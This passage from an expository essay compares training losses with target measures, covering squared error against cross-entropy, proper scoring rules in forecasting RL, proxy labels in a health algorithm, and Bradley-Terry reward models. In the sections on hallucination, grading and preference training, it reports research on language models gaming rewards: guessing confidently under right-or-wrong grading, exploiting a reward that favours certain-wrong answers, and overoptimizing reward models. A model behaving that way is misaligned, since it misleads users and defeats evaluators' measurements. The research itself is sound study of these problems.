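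A more flexible model doesn't help with Crammer and Singer's loss or with the ranking measures, because even the unrestricted minimum of the surrogate doesn't guarantee the best result on the target measure. For ordinary classification with cross-entropy, the argument from flexibility is persuasive up to a point, because a network that came close to the lowest possible population loss would also come close to the lowest possible error rate. But nobody can usually verify that a network's loss is that low, so developers who care about errors still have to count them on held-out data.

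## Does the choice of loss change what a large network learns?

If a network can represent almost any function, the theory gives little reason to prefer one sound loss to another. Researchers can test this by training the same network twice and changing only the loss. The four views lead to different expectations about the result.

On the first view, the two networks should make about the same number of errors, because every classification-calibrated loss leads to the same best classifier, but their probabilities may differ. On the second view, two strictly proper scoring rules should also produce nearly the same probabilities if training gets close to the minimum that all such rules share. If training falls short, each network should do best for users whose cost thresholds its rule weights most heavily, which is why someone who holds the third view would tailor the rule. On the fourth view,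 the result depends on slopes, step sizes and starting points, so the only way to find out is to run the experiment.

### Squared error against cross-entropy

In 2020 nearly everyone trained classifiers with cross-entropy, and most believed it classified better than squared error. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, found little evidence for this belief and compared the two losses on networks then in wide use, including BERT (a pretrained language model), LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads text in sequence), and several image classifiers. They mostly kept the settings other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy and averaged their results over five random starts.

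By their count, squared error did as well as or better than cross-entropy on 22 of 28 tasks, including 12 of 14 in language and 7 of 8 in speech recognition. In vision the two losses performed nearly equally, except with EfficientNet, where cross-entropy was clearly better. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | Network | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, accuracy | BERT | 94.0% | 93.9% |
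| Recognizing paraphrases, accuracy | LSTM with convolutions | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| Wikipedia text, accuracy | Transformer-XL | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| Audiobook speech, word error rate | LSTM with convolutions | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| ImageNet photographs, accuracy | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet photographs, accuracy | EfficientNet | 74.6% | 77.0% |

Most of the differences were small. Across the 14 language tasks, the median gap in accuracy was 0.3 percentage points, and the largest, 3.8 points, came from a task with only 3,700 training examples. Hui and Belkin also equalized computation by training with squared error for only as many passes through the data as cross-entropy had needed. Squared error still matched or beat cross-entropy on 11 of the 14 language tasks, but its lead on the audiobooks shrank from 0.8 points to 0.3.

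Besides swapping the loss, Hui and Belkin changed the learning rate and removed the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For tasks with 42 or more classes, they also rescaled the loss. On ImageNet, for example, they set the target for the correct class to 30 instead of 1 and weighted the error on that class 15 times as heavily as the error on each other class.

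Removing the softmax probably matters most. Half the squared error, applied directly to a score f with target t, has slope f - t, which is large when the score is badly wrong. So a network trained with squared error learns slowly from confident mistakes only when a sigmoid or softmax flattens the slope.

Support vector machines have a similar history. Hui and Belkin cite Ryan Rifkin's 2002 thesis, which found squared error and hinge loss essentially equivalent across a wide range of problems, at a time when most people preferred hinge loss. They also cite a proof by Muthukumar and colleagues that the two losses can produce exactly the same classifier when a model has many more parameters than examples. This is plausible because a margin of exactly 1 on every training example brings both losses to zero.

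Later comparisons have also mostly found small differences. In *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023) added the average squared score of the wrong classes to cross-entropy. The combined loss had the best or joint-best accuracy on 24 of 34 tasks, but they acknowledge that the improvement on any one task is often not significant. In *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, Sarkar (2026) trained small networks with two new strictly proper losses and a third that adds a temporary penalty. On data with clean labels, their average accuracy was within half a percentage point of cross-entropy's.

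These results fit what the first view implies about errors fairly well. EfficientNet is an exception, but its designers tuned it for cross-entropy, and nobody retuned it for squared error in these experiments.

### Probabilities are harder to compare

The evidence on probabilities is less consistent. Hui and Belkin report that Kline and Berardi (2005) found cross-entropy better than squared error at estimating probabilities, using networks with at most five units in each layer. But *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) reports that, in networks with two layers of 500 units, squared error made about as many mistakes as cross-entropy and had a smaller calibration error. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, which researchers usually estimate by grouping similar predictions.

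The way researchers read off the probabilities can matter more than the loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues report 97.7% accuracy for both losses but a calibration error of 1.6% for cross-entropy and 75.0% for squared error. The second figure looks disastrous, but it comes almost entirely from a conversion. Squared error trains the network to output 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. To measure calibration, Hui and colleagues put these outputs through a softmax, which turns a perfect set of outputs into a probability of

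e/(e + 9) = 23%.

If a network is right 97.7% of the time but its reported confidence is 23%, that confidence is about 75 points too low. The original output of 1, read directly as a probability, would have been far closer to the network's actual accuracy.

To test the effect of wrong labels, Sarkar replaced 40% of the training labels in another set of digits with other digits chosen at random, then tested on clean labels. Cross-entropy reached 91.5% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.39, while a variant, generalized cross-entropy, reached 93.4% with an error of 0.03. Cross-entropy's calibration error reflects its low confidence, which is what a strictly proper rule should produce here, because the correct digit had only a 60% chance of being the training label. Generalized cross-entropy is not proper and rewards probabilities more extreme than the true ones, which happened to suit the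 clean test labels.

### Five scoring rules for one forecaster

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested the second view's expectation on a much larger language model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. They used yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether the March 2026 report would show a yearly rise of at least 4% in US consumer prices. The model read news summaries from before a cutoff date, reasoned in writing and stated a probability. They trained it on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965.

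Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train five versions of the same model that differed only in the scoring rule. For each question, the model wrote eight forecasts. The algorithm scored each forecast against the actual outcome, then made those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Training lasted 200 steps of 32 questions each, slightly less than one pass through the data.

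All five rules are strictly proper. They are log loss, the Brier score, the spherical score, and two rules from the family that Buja and colleagues used for tailoring, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the vector of probabilities. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on cost thresholds around 0.2, and Beta(8,8) on thresholds around 0.5.

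Because the algorithm compares forecasts with each other, the differences between their scores drive the learning. If an event happens, the rules reward better forecasts of it very differently:

| Rule | Gain from 10% instead of 1% | Gain from 55% instead of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.30 | 0.20 |
| Brier | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00003 | 0.15 |

Beta(8,8) scores a prediction of 10% almost the same as a prediction of 1%. The next table shows the results on the test questions. Lower is better for the Brier score and calibration error, and higher is better for AUC. Length is the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response.

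| Training rule | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

For comparison, always predicting 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would give a Brier score of 0.204. Every rule improved on the original model, and four of the five had very similar Brier scores. Calibration varied more, from 0.043 with log loss to 0.095 with Beta(8,8).

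If training with a rule most helps the users that rule weights most, each model should beat the others on the rule it was trained with. The models trained with log loss and the Brier score did, but the one trained with Beta(8,8) came last of the five on the Beta(8,8) score, whether Turtel and colleagues scored one forecast per question, the median of five, or all five. In this experiment, someone who weighs errors as Beta(8,8) does would have done better to train with the Brier score. This counts against the simplest version of the third view, that developers should train on exactly the measure they care about.

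That result comes from a single training run, though, and repeated runs can change the ranking. Turtel and colleagues trained the log-loss and Brier versions three times each. The average Brier score was 0.1651 for the log-loss version and 0.1662 for the Brier version, so the Brier version lost its narrow lead on that measure. Average AUC was identical. The log-loss version was still better calibrated on average (0.043 against 0.066), but its worst run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run.

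The two rules differed more clearly under a statistical model that divides a forecaster's errors into bias (probabilities that are too high or too low overall), noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and a lack of information about what will happen. Across the repeated runs, the Brier versions' forecasts contained more information but also more bias and noise. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the Brier version would be more useful to someone who can average many forecasts, since averaging reduces noise.

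The Beta(8,8) version wrote about seven times as much as the spherical version, so part of any difference between the models may come from how long they reasoned. Length can't explain the whole ranking, since the longest responses had the worst scores. Turtel and colleagues also used the same training settings for all the rules, and Watrous found with much smaller networks that a fixed step size can favor one loss over another.

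*REHEARSE* (2025) reports even smaller differences between log and Brier scores, about 0.011 in calibration error, which is within the variation between runs. But this result is weaker evidence about training, because the method uses the rule to score a practice game before the model answers, not to adjust the model's weights.

### When a proper rule is only part of the reward

One proper rule may not be a safe replacement for another when the reward has a second part. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to answer questions and state its confidence. It earned 1 point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of its confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p, the expected reward is

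p - p(1 - p) = p²,

which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

With log loss in place of the Brier score, the expected reward for an answer with a 50% chance of being right is 0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19. The model would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. The same is true whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule, suitably scaled, avoids the problem.

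They also trained separate models to judge whether answers were correct, one with cross-entropy and one with the Brier score. On questions like those in training, both had a Brier score of 0.22. On other kinds of questions, the model trained with cross-entropy had a Brier score of 0.27, better than the 0.32 of the model trained on the Brier score itself (lower is better). So the loss that matched the measure again gave the worse result, though the reason is unclear from this comparison.

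### Changing the loss partway through training

Language models normally learn to predict text with log loss, partly because it needs only the probability of the text that occurred. Other proper scoring rules also need the probabilities of all the alternatives, and there are too many possible passages to compute them all. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by applying the rule to one token at a time, where there are only tens of thousands of alternatives.

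When Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarization models from scratch, the models trained with log loss learned fastest and performed best, and those trained with the Brier score performed worst. One possible reason is that the Brier score has a much smaller slope at the start of training. When about 32,000 tokens are all equally probable, the slope with respect to the correct token's score is about -1 for log loss and -0.00006 for the Brier score. Shao and colleagues also point out that they used settings chosen for log loss.

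Yet switching to the Brier score late in training raised English-to-German translation scores from 27.6 to 28.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Shao and colleagues then trained LLaMA-7B, an existing language model, to follow instructions using either log loss or the Brier score. The Brier version scored 29.2 on the same kind of translation, compared with 25.4 for log loss. In open-ended conversation, models trained with the Brier and spherical scores were better at reasoning and extracting information, while those trained with log loss were better at writing and role-play.

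During the late switch, the translation model's Brier score improved on test data while its log loss got considerably worse. If the model had already reached the true probabilities, no change could have improved either measure. The weights each rule implicitly gives to different errors therefore still mattered, and the two rules moved the model's predictions in different directions.

A crossover experiment in *ConvergeFlow* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the loss itself causes such changes. The experiment further trained two copies of a language flow, a model that produces text by gradually turning random noise into words. The copy trained with squared error on word vectors improved steadily, while the copy trained with cross-entropy showed no consistent improvement. Halfway through, *ConvergeFlow* swapped the losses. The copy that switched to squared error began to improve, and the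 one that switched to cross-entropy got worse. *ConvergeFlow* measured improvement by how predictable the text was to another language model, which is little evidence of whether the flow's own probabilities were accurate.

Squared error on word vectors can give different sets of token probabilities the same loss, because they can average to the same vector. Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, therefore applied the Brier score to the token probabilities. With equal training budgets, this produced more predictable text than either cross-entropy or squared error on the vectors.

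### Features and mistakes at the same accuracy

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined the internal features of networks trained with nine objectives. Some objectives were different losses, and others were cross-entropy with an extra constraint. For each objective, they tuned the settings and trained eight ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Accuracy ranged only from 77.0% to 77.9%, with ordinary cross-entropy lowest.

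They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last-layer features to recognize other things, such as car models. In a separate test, they retrained the whole network on the new task. Class separation in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the network gives images of the same category nearly identical features.

| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen features | Cars, whole network retrained |
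|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Separate yes-or-no cross-entropy for each class | 77.9% | 0.43 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Cross-entropy on angles between vectors | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Networks trained on ImageNet with squared error and cross-entropy differ in accuracy by 0.2 points on ImageNet, but by 45 points when their features are reused to classify cars. Kornblith and colleagues explain this by class separation. A network that gives all sports cars nearly the same features has discarded the details that distinguish one car model from another, which it needs for the new task but not for ImageNet. The effect also appeared on chest X-rays, where frozen features from cross-entropy detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.695 for squared error.

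The loss based on angles has an adjustable number called the temperature. In one experiment, raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but lowered frozen-feature accuracy on cars from 45.1% to 25.7%.

The networks' layers were similar whatever the loss, except in roughly the last third. Retraining changes those late layers substantially, which probably explains why the last column of the table is almost constant. So the choice of loss mattered little here for a developer who plans to retrain the whole network, but a great deal for one who plans to reuse its features as they are.

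The training objective also affected which mistakes the networks made. When two networks both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they had been trained with the same objective, and most of the objectives could be identified from the mistakes. But chance also played a large part. Even the two most similar networks disagreed on 13.9% of the test images, though networks with the same objective hardly differed in accuracy.

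Similar accuracy after swapping the loss therefore supports the first view's claim about the number of errors. But the networks may still differ in the probabilities they assign, which cases they get wrong, and which tasks their features are useful for. Researchers have to measure each of these separately, and repeat the training enough times to distinguish the effect of the loss from the effect of a different random start.

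## Is the error count what users want?

Experiments with large networks support the first view's claim that many losses lead to about the same number of errors. That finding matters only to people who care about the error count. If researchers count errors mainly because it is easy, then proving that a surrogate leads to the fewest errors shows only that minimizing one convenient quantity also minimizes another, not that the classifier is worth using.

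### What accuracy assumes about costs

Accuracy suits only users who consider a miss and a false alarm equally bad. In criminal sentencing, using accuracy would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equal harms, which Flores and colleagues say conflicts with most legal and ethical frameworks. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer may kill the patient, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Patients disagree about how to weigh these harms, so no single weighting suits them all.

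Preventive treatment for breast cancer shows how far the right threshold can be from one half. Guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen when a woman's estimated risk exceeds a threshold, which different authorities set at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A policy that minimized errors would give it only to women whose risk was above 50%. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, one of them adjusted for a threshold of 2%. The adjusted model had the worst Brier score over all thresholds, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others, but it had the best score when they averaged only over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%.

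To find out what researchers measure, Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. The percentages below are shares of the papers that used binary classifiers.

| Conference | Field | Reported accuracy | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | Machine learning | 55.8% | Less common than accuracy |
| FAccT | Fairness and accountability | 61.3% | Less common than accuracy |
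| CHIL | Health | 33.6% | 78.8% |

Fewer than 15% reported a proper scoring rule. These figures are approximate. A stronger language model rechecked the papers Haiku selected, but people checked only a handful. The list of metric names for Haiku's final output also omitted the Brier score, so the survey may undercount it.

Many of these papers compare methods for no particular user, and reporting accuracy makes their results easy to compare. This convention is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that different kinds of error matter equally to anyone. Flores and colleagues also note that researchers often train with log loss and then choose the final model using a measure with a fixed threshold. Log loss reflects performance across the many thresholds that different users might need, so in such cases the surrogate may be closer to what users need than the target it replaces.

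### Few errors and a bad ranking

Hospitals often need to rank patients to decide whom to see first. *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) proves that a classifier with the lowest possible error rate can still rank cases badly, because the error count ignores the order of cases on the same side of the cutoff.

Suppose there are four groups of 100 patients, and two models that rank them by risk:

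| Group | Patients who are sick | Rank in Model A | Rank in Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 3 |

Both models flag groups 1 and 2, so each produces 50 false alarms and 50 misses, an error rate of 25%. No rule based on these groups can do better. But Model A has an AUC of 0.825, and Model B has an AUC of 0.675. If the hospital can offer 100 urgent scans, using Model A to choose who gets them would find 90 sick patients, while using Model B would find 60.

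The reverse inference, from a good ranking to few errors, is safer. Model A's ranking is the best possible, so some cutoff on its scores gives the fewest errors, but someone still has to find that cutoff. If Model A's scores were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the hospital flagged only scores above 0.5, it would flag nobody and miss all 200 sick patients.

Pu and colleagues also bound the extra errors when the ranking is slightly imperfect and the cutoff is well placed. For ten patients, half of them sick, whose probabilities of illness are all at least 10 percentage points from 50%, the extra error rate is at most 25 times the shortfall in AUC. For 1,000 such patients the factor is 2,500, so the bound guarantees nothing if the shortfall is 0.01. In their simulations, the artificial models with the best rankings made the most classification errors. They chose the kinds of error to put into each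 model, so the simulations illustrate the mismatch but don't show how common it is.

They also trained recommendation models on MovieLens-1M, a collection of film ratings. A model trained with cross-entropy on one film at a time placed 15.7% of the relevant films in its top ten. A loss on pairs of films raised this to 18.7%, and a loss on whole lists raised it to 19.4%. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that the choice of loss can matter more for ranking than the small accuracy differences between losses would imply.

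AUC isn't always the right measure of a ranking either. If a search engine puts the only relevant page second out of 1,000, the AUC is 0.999, even though someone who reads only the first result gets nothing useful. NDCG, a common measure that gives more credit for relevant results near the top, falls from 1 to 0.63.

### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A language model can also decline to answer a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading answers discourages this, which helps explain why models state falsehoods confidently. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

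Suppose a model doesn't know the birthdays of 365 people. If it guesses, it will get about one right and 364 wrong. On a right-or-wrong test, it will then rank above an otherwise identical model that admits it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and subtracting t/(1 - t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

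p - (1 - p) · t/(1 - t) = (p - t)/(1 - t),

which is positive only when p is above t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points, and 90% means 9 points. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to a threshold of zero, so it treats a wrong answer as no worse than silence. That can be reasonable for a computer program that the user can test immediately, but it is a bad assumption for the dose of a drug.

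"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

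*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, had the higher accuracy, with 20.6% of its answers right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right but only 20.8% wrong, because it usually abstained. When the instructions said that only right answers would earn credit and told the models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. So the original gap in accuracy reflected how willing each model was to guess, not how much it knew.

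They also tested, on four leading models, a simple way to reduce false answers. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives average scores without and with this check when the question didn't mention the grading.

| Model | Accuracy, without check | Accuracy, with check | Errors cost 1 point, without check | Errors cost 1 point, with check |
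|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who judged models by accuracy would reject the check in all four cases, but one who subtracted a point for each error would adopt it. Stating the grading rule in the question made the models abstain more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

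Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that adjusts well to explicit penalties may still misjudge how much an error matters in an ordinary conversation.

The experiment shows that grading can favor the wrong model, but not that grading made these models guess. *KARL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives more direct evidence about training. It reports that a right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention completely. Earlier methods that rewarded abstention brought it back but made the models substantially less accurate, and in one unstable setting a model quickly came to abstain on every question. As *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out, changing a benchmark's scoring changes the training reward only where developers also train on the benchmark. Otherwise, it can affect models only by influencing which methods and versions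 developers keep.

Some grading has changed since 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives 0 for abstaining, on a scale from -100 to 100. Models were instructed to answer only if they were confident. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but it answered about half of all the questions wrong and scored about -10. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36% and had the best score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. That is a weakness of the measure if users want some answers, even imperfect ones.

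Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, also publishes a broader index of model ability. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now bases 10% of that index on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% on avoiding false answers. The original measure of false answers was the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. If the index still uses that measure, these weights discourage many guesses. For example, a model that is right on 40% of questions and wrong on 30% raises its expected score with one more guess only if the guess is more than about 59% likely to be right. The same index still grades questions from Humanity's Last Exam as right or wrong.

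AI developers have started to report similar measures. Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its accuracy was higher, but its net accuracy, which penalizes wrong answers, was slightly lower.

### When the label is a stand-in

Labels often record something easier to collect than what matters, and penalties and thresholds don't correct for this. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a program that gave extra care to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health systems treated this as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

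Obermeyer and colleagues examined records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the score that led to automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

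The algorithm was good at its stated task of predicting costs. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so an audit that compared predictions with labels would have found little wrong. A better optimizer or a more flexible model would only have made the spending predictions more accurate, and replacing squared error with another sound loss would still have rewarded accurate predictions of spending. A developer could try to correct the scores by weighting some patients more heavily, but choosing the right weights would require information about illness that the spending labels don't contain.

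Changing the label helped. Obermeyer and colleagues trained models in the same way on different labels and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the algorithm's manufacturer, they also found that a label combining health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from the program, but a closer one than total cost.

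Tests of language models can have the same problem. Many use another language model to decide whether an answer is correct, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept long, incorrect answers, even in mathematics. The label then records whether the grader accepted the answer, so a penalty for errors can't discourage false answers that the grader accepts.

### Accepting an error trade-off is a value judgment

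Philosophers discussed the consequences of errors long before machine learning, under the name inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of their scientific work.

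Koray Karaca (2021) applies this argument to classifiers in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*. Building a binary classifier requires a trade-off between false alarms and misses, and Karaca argues that developers can't determine from the data how much weight to give each error. They have to make a social value judgment, which should reflect the values of the people who will use the model. On this argument, developers who choose accuracy still make that judgment, because accuracy gives both errors equal weight.

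Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might be for children or for animals, and the scientist who tests it can't choose one standard of evidence that suits both. The second view of training losses implies the same advice for developers.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and again has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Similarly, someone must decide when a classifier's probabilities are reliable enough to use. A test on 39 pneumonia cases might be enough for a tool that suggests which X-rays to read first, but not for one used to send patients home.

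Jeffrey's reply still lets hospitals that weigh errors differently share a model. But when the model's probabilities are wrong, the scoring rule used in training helps some users more than others, so choosing the rule is a value judgment too.

Choosing AUC doesn't avoid this judgment either. Flores and colleagues cite a result by the statistician David Hand that, for calibrated forecasts, AUC amounts to an average over decision thresholds distributed like the model's scores. A threshold of 1% suits users who consider a miss about 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so AUC gives those users the most weight if most patients have scores near 1%. Scores may be that low because the disease is rare, which is no reason to choose that ratio.

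Developers choose the label before training begins, so reporting probabilities doesn't postpone that choice either. In the case Obermeyer and colleagues studied, even a hospital with perfectly accurate probabilities of high spending could have passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected, whatever threshold it set.

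## Do the training objectives of language models encode what users want?

A language model goes through several stages of training, each with its own objective, whereas an X-ray classifier usually has a single training loss. Whether the objective encodes what users want is therefore a separate question for each stage.

### Predicting the next token

In the first stage, called pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position in a huge collection of text. The loss is the log loss on the token that actually comes next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its token probabilities, so the log losses add up to minus the logarithm of the passage's probability. Next-token cross-entropy is therefore a strictly proper scoring rule for entire texts, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the model gives each text the probability with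 which it occurs in the training collection.

The pretraining objective exactly states the goal of predicting how text continues, but few users share that goal. Suppose 70% of the pages containing the words "The Great Wall of China is visible from" continue with "space". The model with the lowest loss gives "space" a probability of 70%, although the claim is a myth. If a question usually appears in lists of exam questions, the best prediction of what follows it is another question.

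In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely", and is therefore misaligned. Their results support this, since people preferred answers from the team's instruction-trained model over those from GPT-3, an earlier model with more than 100 times as many parameters.

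They first continued training with the same loss on good answers written by people they had hired. This changes what the model predicts, much as Obermeyer and colleagues changed what a health algorithm predicted by replacing spending with illness. The loss still weighs mistakes in the same way. If a model gives 90% probability to both "take" and the correct number in "take 10 mg", each adds 0.105 to the loss, even though a wrong dose could kill someone and a different verb would not.

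One reason to still use this loss is that prediction builds abilities that later training can direct. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is equivalent to training a predictor. (An ideal code needs 3 bits for a token with probability 1/8, so a better predictor stores the same text in fewer bits.) He writes that the other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence this process produces. This argument supports next-token prediction as a means, in line with the fourth view, even though the loss is a textbook example of the second.

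### Learning from comparisons

The next stage uses human judgments. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the better answer a higher score. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, trace the method to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. The formula is much older. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model of paired comparisons in which each competitor has a strength, and A beats B with probability

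e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1/(1 + e^(-(s_A - s_B))).

If s_w is the score of the answer that the person chose and s_l the score of the other, minus the logarithm of the probability of that choice is

ln(1 + e^(-(s_w - s_l))).

This is logistic loss, with the difference between the two scores as the margin. The corresponding target loss is 1 when the reward model puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Preference training therefore has the same form as training the pneumonia classifier, and the score difference can also be converted to a probability. If 75% of people prefer A to B, the difference that minimizes the expected loss is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so, as Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, scores are comparable only within one prompt.

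*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, by Sun, Shen and Ton, argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. Logistic loss on pairs is consistent in this sense, they argue, because minimizing it puts answers in the right order when every answer has a single true quality that drives people's choices. They add that the Bradley-Terry formula isn't essential, because an ordinary classifier trained on the same comparisons can also recover the order.

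The answer changes when people disagree. Suppose that 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. If developers collect all three comparisons equally often, the scores with the lowest expected loss are as follows, with C set to zero:

| Answer | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
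|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 20% | 0 |

The reward model ranks B first and predicts that 58% of users will prefer it to A, but only 40% do. More data or a larger network wouldn't help. The expected loss is lowest only when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, the fitted model always ranks answers by their average win rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that preference training generally produces this ranking when the model's inputs don't include what divides the users. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count.

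The loss fails here as a surrogate for ordering pairs correctly, because the fitted ranking contradicts 33% of individual comparisons, while the ranking A, B, C would contradict 27%. But B may well be a better answer to give than A, since no users rank B last and 40% rank A last. The choice of loss determines how users' conflicting wishes are combined, but few developers choose it with that in mind.

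The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This is harder on the reward model than ranking ordinary pairs, because it rewards exactly those answers whose scores are too high. A small average error on the human comparisons says little about errors at the top of the range. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite work showing that language models overoptimize reward models as training proceeds, and that reward models pick up irrelevant features such as length. Ouyang and colleagues limited the damage by maximizing

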